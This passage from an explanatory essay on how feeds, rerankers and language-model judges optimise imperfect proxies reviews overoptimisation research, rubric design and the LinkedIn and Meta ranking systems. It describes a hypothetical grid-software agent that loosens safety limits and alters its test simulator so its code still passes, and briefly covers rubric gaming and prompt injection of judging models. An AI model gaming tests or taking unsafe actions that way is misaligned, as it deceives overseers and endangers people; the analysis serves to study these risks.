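Developers of chatbots have studied strong selection more carefully than anyone who runs a feed. They train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people prefer. Then they either train the chatbot to score well on the reward model, or have it write n answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n.

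Measuring the damage would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, which served as the proxies. As they selected harder on a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, the results followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

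Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the chatbot would otherwise write, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gold score peaks when d reaches α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. Because d grows slowly as candidates are added, this sixty-fold increase raised it only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

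Normally distributed errors can't explain the decline, because with them a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects. For example, a proxy might learn from typical answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the problem. The damage in this experiment came from searching harder, and the chatbot's size made little difference. The gold score peaked at almost the same d for chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes compared.

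*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that a similar formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of selection depends on data. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 answers. Their theory and experiments suggest that

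achievable gain ∝ √(smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on how far optimisation may move the answers. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further selection brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

The formula explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels. A version with log M in place of its square root explained 99.0%, so the exact shape of the relationship is less certain than the fact that it changes slowly with M. Aouad and colleagues also used a model as their source of truth and have not yet tested the result with human preferences.

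### Mistakes about the best answers

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine which of a proxy's mistakes cause the damage. In their model, the true quality of answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the proxy ranks some of the answers in exactly the reverse order.

Suppose a proxy reverses the order of the best half of answers but ranks the rest correctly. It then ranks answers just above the median highest, so unlimited optimisation ends with a quality of 0.5, the average for answers chosen at random. If a proxy reverses the worst half instead, unlimited optimisation still finds the best answer. Both proxies misplace the same number of answers, but only the first does harm under strong selection. Zhang and colleagues found that a proxy which correctly ranked just the top 10% gave nearly the best possible results at moderate optimisation pressure, even if it got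 the rest wrong.

Proxies are often least accurate about the best answers. The researchers had GPT-4.1, a language model, write a rubric for each of a set of questions, then checked how often the rubrics preferred the same answer in a pair as GPT-4.1 did when it judged the pair directly. The two agreed on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker chatbot and 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. The researchers counted ties as mistakes, so the second figure doesn't mean that the rubrics did worse than a coin toss. Ties are still a problem for a ranking, because they leave the order of the top items to chance.

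### What more capable systems can reach

All of these systems choose among answers a chatbot would plausibly write. A more capable system could bring about outcomes its designers never considered. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses a system that knows its environment fully and maximises a fixed score based only on outcomes.

Researchers have calculated how much information about people's preferences the score must contain to keep results above a safety threshold. The rarer safe outcomes are among all possible ones, the more information it takes to pick one out. That outcome may be unreachable, so the score must also be right about alternatives. If each outcome has only a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the score must be right about roughly a million of them.

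One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score falls with each power cut and rises with each simulation test its code passes. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An incompetent agent would be safer because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

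Marklund and colleagues also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a fairly mild condition, there is always some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation that improves on the starting point, even if the proxy contains very little information. This fits the omitted-attribute model described earlier, in which true utility rose before it fell.

The paper's main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. Human preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. The paper extends the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argues that the information needed would still be enormous, but it leaves other forms of generalisation to future work. A ranking system, which only reorders existing items, is also much more limited than the agent in the theorem.

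### From chatbots to rankings

Best-of-n is a form of ranking. The chatbot supplies candidates and the reward model sorts them, much as X's retrieval model supplies posts for its ranking model to sort. The arithmetic of selection therefore applies to both, although the experimental figures may not.

Search engines provide the most direct evidence. Many use a fast method to find candidate documents and a model that needs more computation, a reranker, to order them. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren et al., 2024) tested rerankers on increasing numbers of documents. The gains shrank, and beyond a certain number the results got worse. The rerankers often gave high scores to documents that shared neither words nor meaning with the query, which looks very like the rare, huge errors in the example above.

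Other results are mixed. *SciRet* (2026) tested a reranker trained on general web searches on scientific papers. The share of relevant results in the top five fell from 60% to 40.4% at the study's 1K scale and to 36.8% at 5K. The decline was larger at 5K, but most of it was already present at 1K, probably because the reranker's training didn't match the subject. In *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026), by contrast, rerankers built on language models improved as the number of candidates rose from 10 to 20 to 50. Considering more candidates helped more than using a larger model or letting it reason for longer. Fifty candidates may be too few for results to start getting worse, or these rerankers may make fewer absurd mistakes.

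*Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking* (2026) warns that rerankers may not improve with scale the way language models do, and says there is still no principled account of how they do improve. Unlike all these systems, feeds show dozens of items at once, so a single badly wrong score wastes one place instead of spoiling the whole result. A feed's gains will probably shrink as it scores more posts. Whether those gains would turn into losses depends on how its largest errors are distributed, which outsiders can't see.

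### One rule for everyone

Operators can apply a ranking system to more people without making it search any harder. If a hospital's formula ranks 1% of patients too low, using it in a thousand similar hospitals multiplies the number of patients affected by a thousand, although the error rate stays the same. Wider use also changes how errors combine.

Suppose nurses at 100 hospitals decide who should be seen first, and each misjudges the needs of a certain kind of patient by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. Some nurses are too harsh and others too lenient. If ρ is the correlation between any two nurses' errors, the average error across n hospitals has a standard deviation of

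√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose one nurse at each of 100 hospitals judges how urgently a certain kind of patient needs care, and each nurse's typical error is 1 unit. If the nurses err independently, their errors mostly cancel, and the average error across the hospitals is typically about 0.10 units. Patients of that kind then get roughly fair treatment overall, though not at every hospital. If all 100 hospitals instead use one formula that is as inaccurate as a single nurse, they all make the same error, so nothing cancels and the average error is typically 1 unit.

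The comparison favours the nurses only if they don't share the same prejudices. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the figure for 100 nurses rises to 0.46. The figure for a formula whose errors are half as large as a single nurse's is about the same, at 0.50. The case against a single rule therefore depends on how independent the human rankers are, and they may not be very independent if they trained at the same schools and work to the same guidelines.

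A shared rule also takes away second chances. Suppose each of five employers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If they judge independently, all five will reject her about 3 times in 10,000. If they all use the same software with that error rate on the same application, all five will reject her 20% of the time.

The health-care software described earlier repeated its error in this way, first at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied and then across the manufacturer's national data. Human judgement wouldn't necessarily have been fairer, but the hospitals couldn't correct one another's mistakes while they all used the same prediction target.

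### Rankings that change what they rank

Given time, people respond to what a ranking rewards. The psychologist Donald Campbell observed that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story from colonial India in which the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to kill, and India ended up with more cobras than before.

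In one model of the cobra effect, people find and start to vary something that affects the measure but hardly varied when the operator chose that measure. For instance, few posts end with a request to name the most overrated city until a feed starts rewarding comments, and then many do. Tests on older posts couldn't have revealed the problem, because hardly any of those posts used the trick.

Rankings can only reorder what exists, which gives some protection against errors in the objective, but much of that protection is also lost when publishers adapt. If a thousand publishers each try ten headlines and copy whichever spreads furthest, together they have searched ten thousand headlines for high scores, even though the ranking model hasn't changed. The Polish party described this kind of search when it reported posting more negative content after Facebook's ranking change.

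The ranking also affects the data its model learns from next. Suppose two kinds of post are equally appealing, so that 10% of the people who see either one click on it. On the first day, each gets 100 views, and by chance the first gets 12 clicks and the second 8. The system therefore gives the first kind 900 of the next 1,000 views. If exactly 10% of those views lead to clicks, the click totals are 102 and 18. A model trained on these totals would rate the first kind as more than five times as popular.

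Dividing by views mostly solves this, because the rates are then 10.2% and 9.0% and converging. But if the system had given the first kind all of the next 1,000 views, its estimate for the second would have stayed at 8%. It would keep ranking the second kind lower, even though the first was no better, and would never collect the data to correct the mistake.

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X measured part of a loop like this. The algorithmic feed led people to follow new accounts, which changed the posts the ranking could choose from later.

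Retraining can reduce errors if the new data come from outside the loop. Gao and colleagues consider splitting a fixed amount of training into k rounds, with fresh human judgements before each. Under simplifying assumptions, the final gold score rises in proportion to log k, because the new judgements cover the unusual answers that the chatbot has begun to produce, though ordinary random errors remain. Retraining a feed only on clicks adds evidence of what people click on, but not of whether they were glad they did.

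### Metrics that become targets for teams

The people who build the ranking also respond to metrics. Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) says that metrics are useful for measuring systems and motivating people, but warns that using them naively can distort a system in ways that undermine its original goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that current business practices make such failures worse.

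One reason is that a company selects among changes just as its ranking selects among posts. Suppose a team tests 100 changes and launches the one that raises the metric most. If the true effects and the noise in the tests are equally variable, the earlier table applies, and half of the winner's measured gain is noise. Repeating the test would expose the noise, but some changes, such as a notification that provokes arguments, would pass again because they really do raise the metric by exploiting the gap between it and the goal. The more changes a company tests, the more of these it will find and launch, even if nobody intends to exploit the gap.

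A metric also becomes harder to drop as more work depends on it. Teams use it in their plans and reviews, other models learn to predict it, and years of test results are based on it. A proposal to replace it will usually look bad at first, because it worsens a number everyone watches and improves one that few people trust yet. Facebook's habit of judging repairs to MSI by their effect on MSI, described earlier, fits this pattern.

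A company that changed its metric every quarter couldn't tell whether it was improving, and its teams could pick whichever measure flattered them. But keeping a metric stable becomes a problem when that metric is also the only test for its proposed replacement.

### What a large operator can find out

Scale also makes errors easier to detect. If the standard deviation of viewing time is about equal to its mean, an experiment with 1,000 people in each group measures the difference between groups with a standard error of about 4.5% of the mean. With a million in each group, the standard error is 0.14%. Only the larger experiment could reliably detect a change like the 0.5% fall in watch time that YouTube saw when it demoted tabloid-style videos, so a small forum could make the same change and never learn its effect.

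A shared rule is also easier to fix. Retraining 100 nurses who each make different mistakes would take years, but changing one prediction target removed most of the error in the health-care software.

However, a bigger experiment makes the operator more certain only about what it measures. Measuring clicks shows very precisely how a change affects clicks, but finding the gap between clicks and satisfaction requires some direct evidence of satisfaction, and the amount of that evidence has to grow with the system. Under Aouad and colleagues' upper bound, an operator needs at least about ten times as many comparisons to make full use of ten times as many candidates. Unlike clicks, survey answers don't accumulate that fast without effort.

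An operator with a limited number of human judgements can find more errors by using them on the highest-scoring items. In the example with one glitched score in every thousand, checking 100 random posts out of 10,000 gives about a 10% chance of finding a glitch, while checking the 100 highest-scoring posts will find nearly all the glitches.

Zhang and colleagues improved their rubrics in a similar way. They repeatedly took the two answers with the highest scores, had a language model identify what distinguished them, and added that to the criteria. Chatbots trained on the improved rubrics began to over-optimise much later. The rubrics' agreement with the judge on pairs of strong answers rose from 40.3% to between 47.9% and 49.2%, which is still less than half.

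## What changes when the criteria are written in words for a language model?

The operator of a professional network might want its feed to favour useful career advice. With numeric weights, the operator has to find signals that tend to accompany such advice, such as clicks, saves or survey answers. A language model can instead read each post and assess it against the phrase "useful career advice", so the operator can specify qualities that clicks don't measure.

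The model's judgement is still a proxy, because "useful" is as vague in a prompt as in a mission statement. When Facebook turned "meaningful" into points, its staff had to choose the point values and write them down. An operator that only puts "meaningful" in a prompt skips that step, so the model applies a default interpretation that the operator didn't choose and may never see.

### How a language model produces an order

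The simplest method asks the model to score one item at a time, and ordinary software then sorts the scores. This produces many ties, since a thousand posts scored from 1 to 5 share only five possible scores. Asking the model which of two items should come first tends to separate close cases better, but comparing every pair of n items takes n(n − 1)/2 requests, which is 10 for five bug reports and 499,500 for a thousand posts. The answers can also be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, so that no order satisfies them all. For a short list, the operator can put all the items in one prompt and ask the model to return them in order. An item's rank may then depend on what else is in the prompt and where the item appeared in it.

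A rubric splits the judgement into parts. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe two ways to put the parts back together. In one, the model answers yes or no for each criterion, and software calculates

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where c is 1 if the item meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An item that meets an essential and an optional criterion but fails an important one therefore scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. This is the same kind of weighted sum as a feed's value function, with verdicts in place of predicted actions.

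In the other version, the model receives the whole rubric, including the labels, and returns a single score from 1 to 10. "Essential" then has no fixed value, so the operator can't look up how much failing one criterion counts against meeting the others.

### Five bug reports and one word

Suppose a software team tells an agent, a language model that can carry out tasks, to rank five bug reports by "impact on the product". The reports contain these figures.

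| Bug | Users affected | Severity (1 to 5) | Monthly revenue at stake | Days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Misaligned button on the home page | 40,000 | 1 | $0 | 1 |
| B: Checkout rejects some cards | 900 | 4 | $60,000 | 10 |
| C: Simultaneous edits delete a file | 150 | 5 | $5,000 | 15 |
| D: Search misses recent items | 12,000 | 3 | $8,000 | 4 |
| E: Export fails for one large customer | 30 | 2 | $45,000 | 2 |

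"Impact" could reasonably mean how many people a bug affects, how badly it affects them, or how much money it puts at risk.

| Reading of "impact" | Order |
|---|---|
| Most users affected | A, D, B, C, E |
| Most severe | C, B, D, E, A |
| Most revenue at stake | B, E, D, C, A |

The misaligned button comes first on one reading and last on the other two. If the agent also accounts for effort by ranking on revenue per day of work, bug E comes first. Four of the five bugs can therefore top the list even if the agent reads every number correctly.

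A score that combines two criteria may still depend mostly on one of them. Ranking the five bugs by users multiplied by severity gives exactly the same order as ranking them by users alone. The number of users varies more than a thousandfold across the bugs and severity only fivefold, so severity has little chance to change the order.

The team could settle the order with a longer instruction:

> First list the bugs that delete or expose customers' data, with those affecting the most users at the top. Then list the rest by monthly revenue at stake, highest first, and break ties by the number of users affected. Ignore the time a fix would take. Put any report with a missing figure in a separate list.

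The order is now C, B, E, D, A, which none of the earlier readings produced. To write the instruction, the team had to decide that deleting 150 people's files matters more than losing $60,000 a month in sales, a decision it had been able to avoid by using the word "impact".

Once that decision is made, a spreadsheet could do the sorting. The language model is still useful for reading the reports, such as working out whether "my changes vanished" means that the software deleted a file. The criteria also remain somewhat vague, since "revenue at stake" might mean the sales that a bug is costing now or everything the affected customers pay. The $45,000 for bug E could be the whole value of a contract that the customer does not intend to cancel.

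### How well models guess what a prompt leaves out

People often leave requirements out of instructions and rely on common sense to fill the gaps. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models fill these gaps. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. Automatic checkers, which agreed with people on 95.6% of a sample, then tested the output against the stated and unstated requirements.

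In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was highest for format requirements (70.7%), such as putting a summary at the top, and lowest for requirements that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather. Leaving a requirement out lowered the models' accuracy on it by 22.6% on average.

The researchers didn't test ranking, but the weakness on conditional requirements is worrying there because many of the most important rules in a queue are exceptions, such as putting data loss first even when it affects only a few people.

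The guesses were also unstable. Accuracy on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much between prompts as accuracy on stated ones. When the researchers moved the same prompts to a newer version of a model, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model was 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim, although the prompts had not changed.

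An operator that relies on a model's default reading of "impact" can test the prompt, approve the order it gives, and later get a different order from the same prompt because the supplier has updated the model. By contrast, a numeric weight of 5 on replies stays at 5 until somebody edits it.

Stating every requirement can also make a model less accurate. When Yang and colleagues put more requirements into a prompt, accuracy on the stated ones fell by as much as 19%, with larger drops for smaller models. They got better results by using software to find the requirements a model needed to see and leave out those it already met. Their methods improved accuracy by 4.8% on average, and the one that chose what to include could also shorten prompts by 43%.

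The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones probably guess more and cope with longer instructions, since the strongest of the three models compared on guessing, o3-mini, already did better than the weakest. But even a very capable model can't fill every gap by guessing. It can't infer from the word "impact", for example, whether a particular company would rather protect files or sales.

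### Choosing the criteria

A rubric makes some of these choices explicit, and there is decent evidence that it helps. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small language model on medical questions, using another model's scores as the reward. They tested the results on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

| How the judging model scored answers in training | HealthBench score |
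|---|---|
| Single overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Single score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

HealthBench grades by rubric, so it may favour models trained with rubrics. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because in a separate experiment, rubric training also improved results on multiple-choice science questions by up to a relative 7% over scoring without a rubric.

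Whether a rubric was based on a reference answer mattered more than who wrote it. Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer were hardly better than simply comparing the response with the reference. Fixed, generic criteria such as "response is concise" did worse than criteria written for each question, because they missed what a particular question required.

Gunjal and colleagues used each rubric only to compare answers to the same question, so an operator ranking mixed items can't copy this part of the design directly. If a team wrote one rubric for payment bugs and another for display bugs, it couldn't tell from a 0.8 on the first and a 0.7 on the second which bug should come first.

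Someone also has to decide which criteria to include. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had a language model draft rubrics for legal and financial reviews of companies and suppliers. For each of four test tasks, experienced practitioners had already written a rubric of 58 to 73 criteria, which the system never saw. The system generated between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task, and on average these covered 87.6% of what the practitioners had asked for.

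A rubric with hundreds of criteria is unwieldy, so the system ranked the candidate criteria and kept the top 60. These covered only 34.9% of the practitioners' criteria. Choosing 60 by checking them against the practitioners' rubric would have covered 87.6%, as much as the full set of candidates did. A real selector wouldn't have that rubric, so the difference overstates how much a better method could gain, but the ranking did place good criteria too low to be kept.

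The cause is again a flawed objective, this time in the ranking the system used to choose its own criteria. It scored each candidate by its similarity to its nearest neighbours, on the assumption that a requirement which keeps recurring is probably important. This favours requirements that the model repeats in many wordings over one that appears only once.

The size of the gap is provisional because there were only four test tasks, and a language model decided whether two criteria meant the same thing, without an independent human check.

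### Weighting the criteria

Many systems give every criterion the same weight. Trivial criteria can then together outweigh an essential one, even though equal weighting looks neutral. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, where a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing beats a plain "Paris" because it meets more criteria.

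One method has a language model compare the criteria two at a time. It presents each pair in both orders, since the order can change the model's answer, and counts a preference only if both answers agree. For each preference counted, the more important criterion should have α times the weight of the other. If the preferences are consistent with one another, these ratios determine the weights. Otherwise, the method asks the model to reconsider and then takes the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, a standard way to find weights that approximately match all the ratios.

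Suppose the rubric for the question about France has three criteria: correctness, a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores 2/3 and the right one 1/3. If the model judges correctness more important than each of the others and treats those two as equal, the weights are

α / (α + 2), 1 / (α + 2) and 1 / (α + 2)

At α = 3, the right answer scores 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. The right answer scores higher only if α is above 2, and adding trivial criteria would raise that threshold.

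The method picked the better answer more often than equal weighting did on all six sets of paired answers tested. The gains were modest, with accuracy rising from 77.1% to 79.5% on one set and from 72.0% to 76.2% on the set with the largest relative gain. The researchers chose α separately for each set, which may slightly inflate the results. Asking a model to assign all the weights at once did slightly worse than equal weighting on two of the six sets.

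Another approach, from *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is to put each criterion to the model in six wordings with the same meaning and give the criterion less weight if the verdicts split. In the paper's example of the problem, a nervous person asks for help with an interview. A curt answer scores 4/5 and a warm one 3/5, because the model wrongly credits the curt answer with an empathetic tone.

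Pan and colleagues report that their weights improve agreement with human preferences. But models judge format and length more consistently than tone and helpfulness, so discounting unstable verdicts shifts the ranking towards qualities that are easy to check. An operator that adopted written criteria because clicks couldn't capture warmth could end up with a ranking that mostly rewards length.

### When the words need judgement

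In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) had several language models mark about 1,500 Estonian essays from trial exams in the 9th and 12th grades. The rubric contained words such as "captivating", "clear" and "rich and unique". Two people had already marked each essay. The models scored each essay from 0 to 3 on nine criteria, for a maximum of 27 points, and received only one criterion at a time so that one score couldn't influence another.

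On average, the best model's total for a 9th-grade essay differed by 2.66 points from the mean of the two human marks. For vocabulary, where the criterion is richness, human markers disagreed enough that the models' errors were close to the variation between markers.

However, models differ in how strictly they apply the same rubric. On the 9th-grade essays, GPT-4.1 gave 1.71 points more than the human average and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 3.66 points less. On the 12th-grade essays, GPT-4.1 gave 4.68 points more than the human average. When the researchers told it more firmly not to be lenient, the gap fell only to 4.27 points.

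If a model inflates every score by the same amount, the order doesn't change. But the order is distorted when an operator mixes models or switches between them partway through. On average, GPT-4.1 would have given the same 9th-grade essay over 5 points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so if each marked part of a queue, the essays' order would depend largely on which model marked them.

Human markers are a weak standard for judging the models. In the real upper secondary exam of 2024, 8.5% of essays needed a third marker because the first two differed so much, and 60% of the 96 appeals led to a higher mark. People also have trouble with vague descriptors, but disagreement between two markers reveals the vagueness, and using a single model to mark every essay removes that check.

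### Meeting the letter of a rubric

Repeated agreement doesn't prove that a rubric works. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) treat a rubric as a measurement specification, meaning that changing its wording changes what the judging model measures. A model using a rubric that asks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent reply that promises customers 60 days to return electronics when the shop's policy allows 30.

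The researchers therefore checked whether each criterion was well formed, whether different judges gave the same scores, whether the rubric helped predict which answers people preferred, and how easily an answer could score well while defeating the criterion's purpose. They compared six ways of producing rubrics, and none did best on all four checks. For example, the method with the highest agreement between judges didn't produce the rubrics that were hardest to exploit.

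In a test of how easily a rubric could be gamed, one model read a criterion and wrote an answer meant to score well while violating the criterion's intent. A second model scored the answer. A third, which saw neither the score nor the trick, decided whether the answer violated the intent. With the original rubrics, 46.4% of attempts scored highly and were judged to violate the intent.

The researchers then rewrote the criteria using the failures as a guide. They added clauses about what not to reward, capped the score when something essential was missing, and split broad criteria into narrower ones. The success rate of the attacks fell to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed. These were deliberate attacks, so the figures don't show how often ordinary answers get undeservedly high scores. Language models also filled all three roles, and they may share blind spots.

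In a ranking, the people who write the items have the role of attacker. A written criterion has a clear advantage over a weight because it can name and exclude a known trick, such as ending a post with "Comment 'Yes' if you agree". But a criterion such as "professional insight" encourages people to write posts that sound insightful and contain nothing new. Such loose wording leaves the ranking open to the over-optimisation described earlier.

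Written criteria also allow an attack that a weighted sum doesn't, called prompt injection. An author can hide an instruction to the judging model, such as a request for full marks, in the text being judged. Karjus and colleagues included this among the risks they examined.

### What LinkedIn's language models do

LinkedIn published an account of its rebuilt feed on 12 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU-powered ranking* (2026). Social Media Today quotes the company as describing a ranking system "powered by LLMs" (large language models) that better identifies what a post is about. The technical papers describe something closer to X's system, although the company's description could easily lead a reader to conclude that a language model now reads every post and ranks it by written criteria.

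*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the part that orders the posts. Like X's ranker, it is a transformer that processes a sequence of posts and actions instead of words. It takes up to 1,000 posts that a member has seen, and how the member responded to each, and predicts whether they will like, comment on, share or spend a long time on each new post. LinkedIn then combines the predictions using weights. In live tests, the new ranker increased time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%.

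LinkedIn also uses a language model to find candidate posts for its feed. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes how the company's engineers took a ready-made model and trained it further on the site's engagement data. The model can connect a member's interest in electrical engineering with posts about small nuclear reactors, even if the two share no keywords. The published version, by Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues (2026), reports significant gains in engagement among newer members. Another language model turns members' profiles into numbers for the ranker, which helps most with people who have done little on the site.

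In both cases, the language model improves the operator's knowledge of posts and people. The objective still consists of predicted actions and their weights.

LinkedIn's researchers have also explored ranking from instructions with *360Brew* (2025), a single model that takes ranking tasks as written prompts, so that product designers can change a task by editing text. Hertel and colleagues later tried rankers built on language models for the feed but found that their own design offered the best combination of results and efficiency. The feed has to score hundreds of posts within a few hundred milliseconds, tens of thousands of times a second. Marking the 9th-grade essays in Estonia with GPT-4.1 cost about $20, but the marks weren't needed that quickly.

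LinkedIn does use written criteria to check the feed. Tim Jurka, a vice president of engineering, told the podcast Software Engineering Daily (2026) that product managers write "policies" describing, for example, what makes a post timely or inauthentic. Each policy is a text file that works much like a prompt. An AI assistant applies it to sample posts and shows the product manager the scores. If the manager disagrees with a score, the assistant revises the policy's wording.

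Writing the criteria in words gives people who don't write ranking code a say in what counts as quality, and the saved versions show how the definition has changed. Jurka contrasted this approach with the older practice of optimising for one thing and hoping that interesting posts would follow. Much of the manager's judgement seems to enter through reactions to examples, which is sensible if wording alone is as unreliable as the experiments suggest. But the saved policy is an incomplete record, because a change in the underlying model could alter the scores while the wording stays the same.

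It isn't clear how much influence the policies have. Jurka said the feed still combines predictions of comments, reshares, viewing time and skips, with weights tailored to each member. Hertel and colleagues list time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares as the key measures in live tests. Neither Jurka nor Hertel and colleagues explain what happens when a change raises those measures but scores worse against a policy. If a low policy score can block a launch, the policies are part of the objective; otherwise, they are a quality check on an engagement ranking.

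### Letting users write part of the instruction

In October 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could tell its ranking system in their own words what they wanted to see in Feed and Reels, its short-video service. A page called "Your algorithm" lets them add and manage topics. When someone marks a post "interested" or "not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked, and it adjusts the recommendations within the same session.

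Criteria written in words can capture information that clicks miss. Someone who hides a video about marathon training might dislike running, or might have just broken an ankle. They can write a sentence telling Facebook which is true and whether to bring the videos back in the spring.

Meta describes combining the user's written request with the engagement signals it already uses. It sets the weight of each, but doesn't say how much the request counts when the two conflict. Suppose a user asks for fewer political arguments but keeps commenting on them. If, hypothetically, the request lowers the score of such posts by 10% and their predicted comments raise it by 30%, the user will keep seeing them despite the request.

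The announcement also includes no test results, so there is no public evidence yet on how closely the feed follows such requests. The next section discusses how many people use controls like this one.

### What the operator still decides

An operator could now hand almost every step to language models. One can propose the criteria, another can choose and weight them, and a third can apply them. Some of the experiments support doing this. Gunjal and colleagues generally got better results when the judging model combined the criteria itself than when they fixed the weights, although fixed weights are easier to inspect.

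Those experiments had a standard outside the rubric for comparing methods, such as doctors' criteria or people's choices between two answers. For "impact on the product", no such standard exists until the team creates one. If the team delegates the criteria, weights and verdicts to a general-purpose model, it still has an objective, but most of that objective comes from the company that trained the model, which knew nothing about the product.

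The choice of model also becomes part of the objective. Roy and colleagues treat the rubric and the judging model together as the measuring instrument, so changing either one changes what the ranking rewards. Two hospitals could adopt the same written triage policy and put patients in different orders because they bought different models.

Yang, Shi and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing the requirements they care about, including those the prompt doesn't state. The team could keep twenty pairs of old bug reports whose order it has already agreed, including awkward ones such as a deleted file against a failed sale, and rerun them whenever it edits the instruction or the supplier updates the model. If a pair changes places, the ranking is based on something different, even if nobody has changed the wording.

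## Can operators specify something better, and at what cost?

A feed's operator has no set of agreed answers like the software team's pairs of bug reports, because users can differ on which posts are worth their time. The operator has to get evidence of value from the users, most directly by asking them.

### Asking users about single posts

Surveys about single posts, such as the "worth my time" question described earlier, are already common. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using them. Surveys have an advantage over engagement data because operators choose the respondents at random, whereas a small fraction of users often accounts for most engagement.

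Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how Facebook does this for its short videos. Every day, Facebook asks a random sample of viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Meta converts the answers to yes or no and weights them to correct for differences between people who answer and people who don't. A small model then learns to predict the answer from the main ranking model's existing predictions and some new information about viewers and videos.

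The system modestly raises the scores of videos with high predicted interest and lowers the scores of those with low predicted interest. Meta also uses the survey model to help choose candidates, which reduces the risk that retrieval and ranking optimise for different objectives.

Social Media Today reported that the surveys had raised the match between Meta's recommendations and users' true interests from 48.3% to more than 70%, but those two numbers come from different measures.

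| Measure | Meaning | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Of the videos the system picked as matches, the share that viewers also called matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Of the videos that viewers called matches, the share the system picked | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | The share of all videos the system judged correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The 48.3% figure is the precision of Meta's old rules, while "more than 70%" matches only the new model's accuracy. On a like-for-like basis, precision rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. All these figures measure how well a system predicts survey answers, not the share of Reels that match people's interests.

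Together, the figures imply that viewers called about 39% of the surveyed videos a match. A system that always guessed "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The new model is clearly more accurate than that, but it still misjudges more than a quarter of the videos.

Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings are unsurprising because Meta had trained the model on the same survey. The rise in engagement is more informative because Meta didn't train the survey model to predict it. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure.

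### Why survey answers are hard to use

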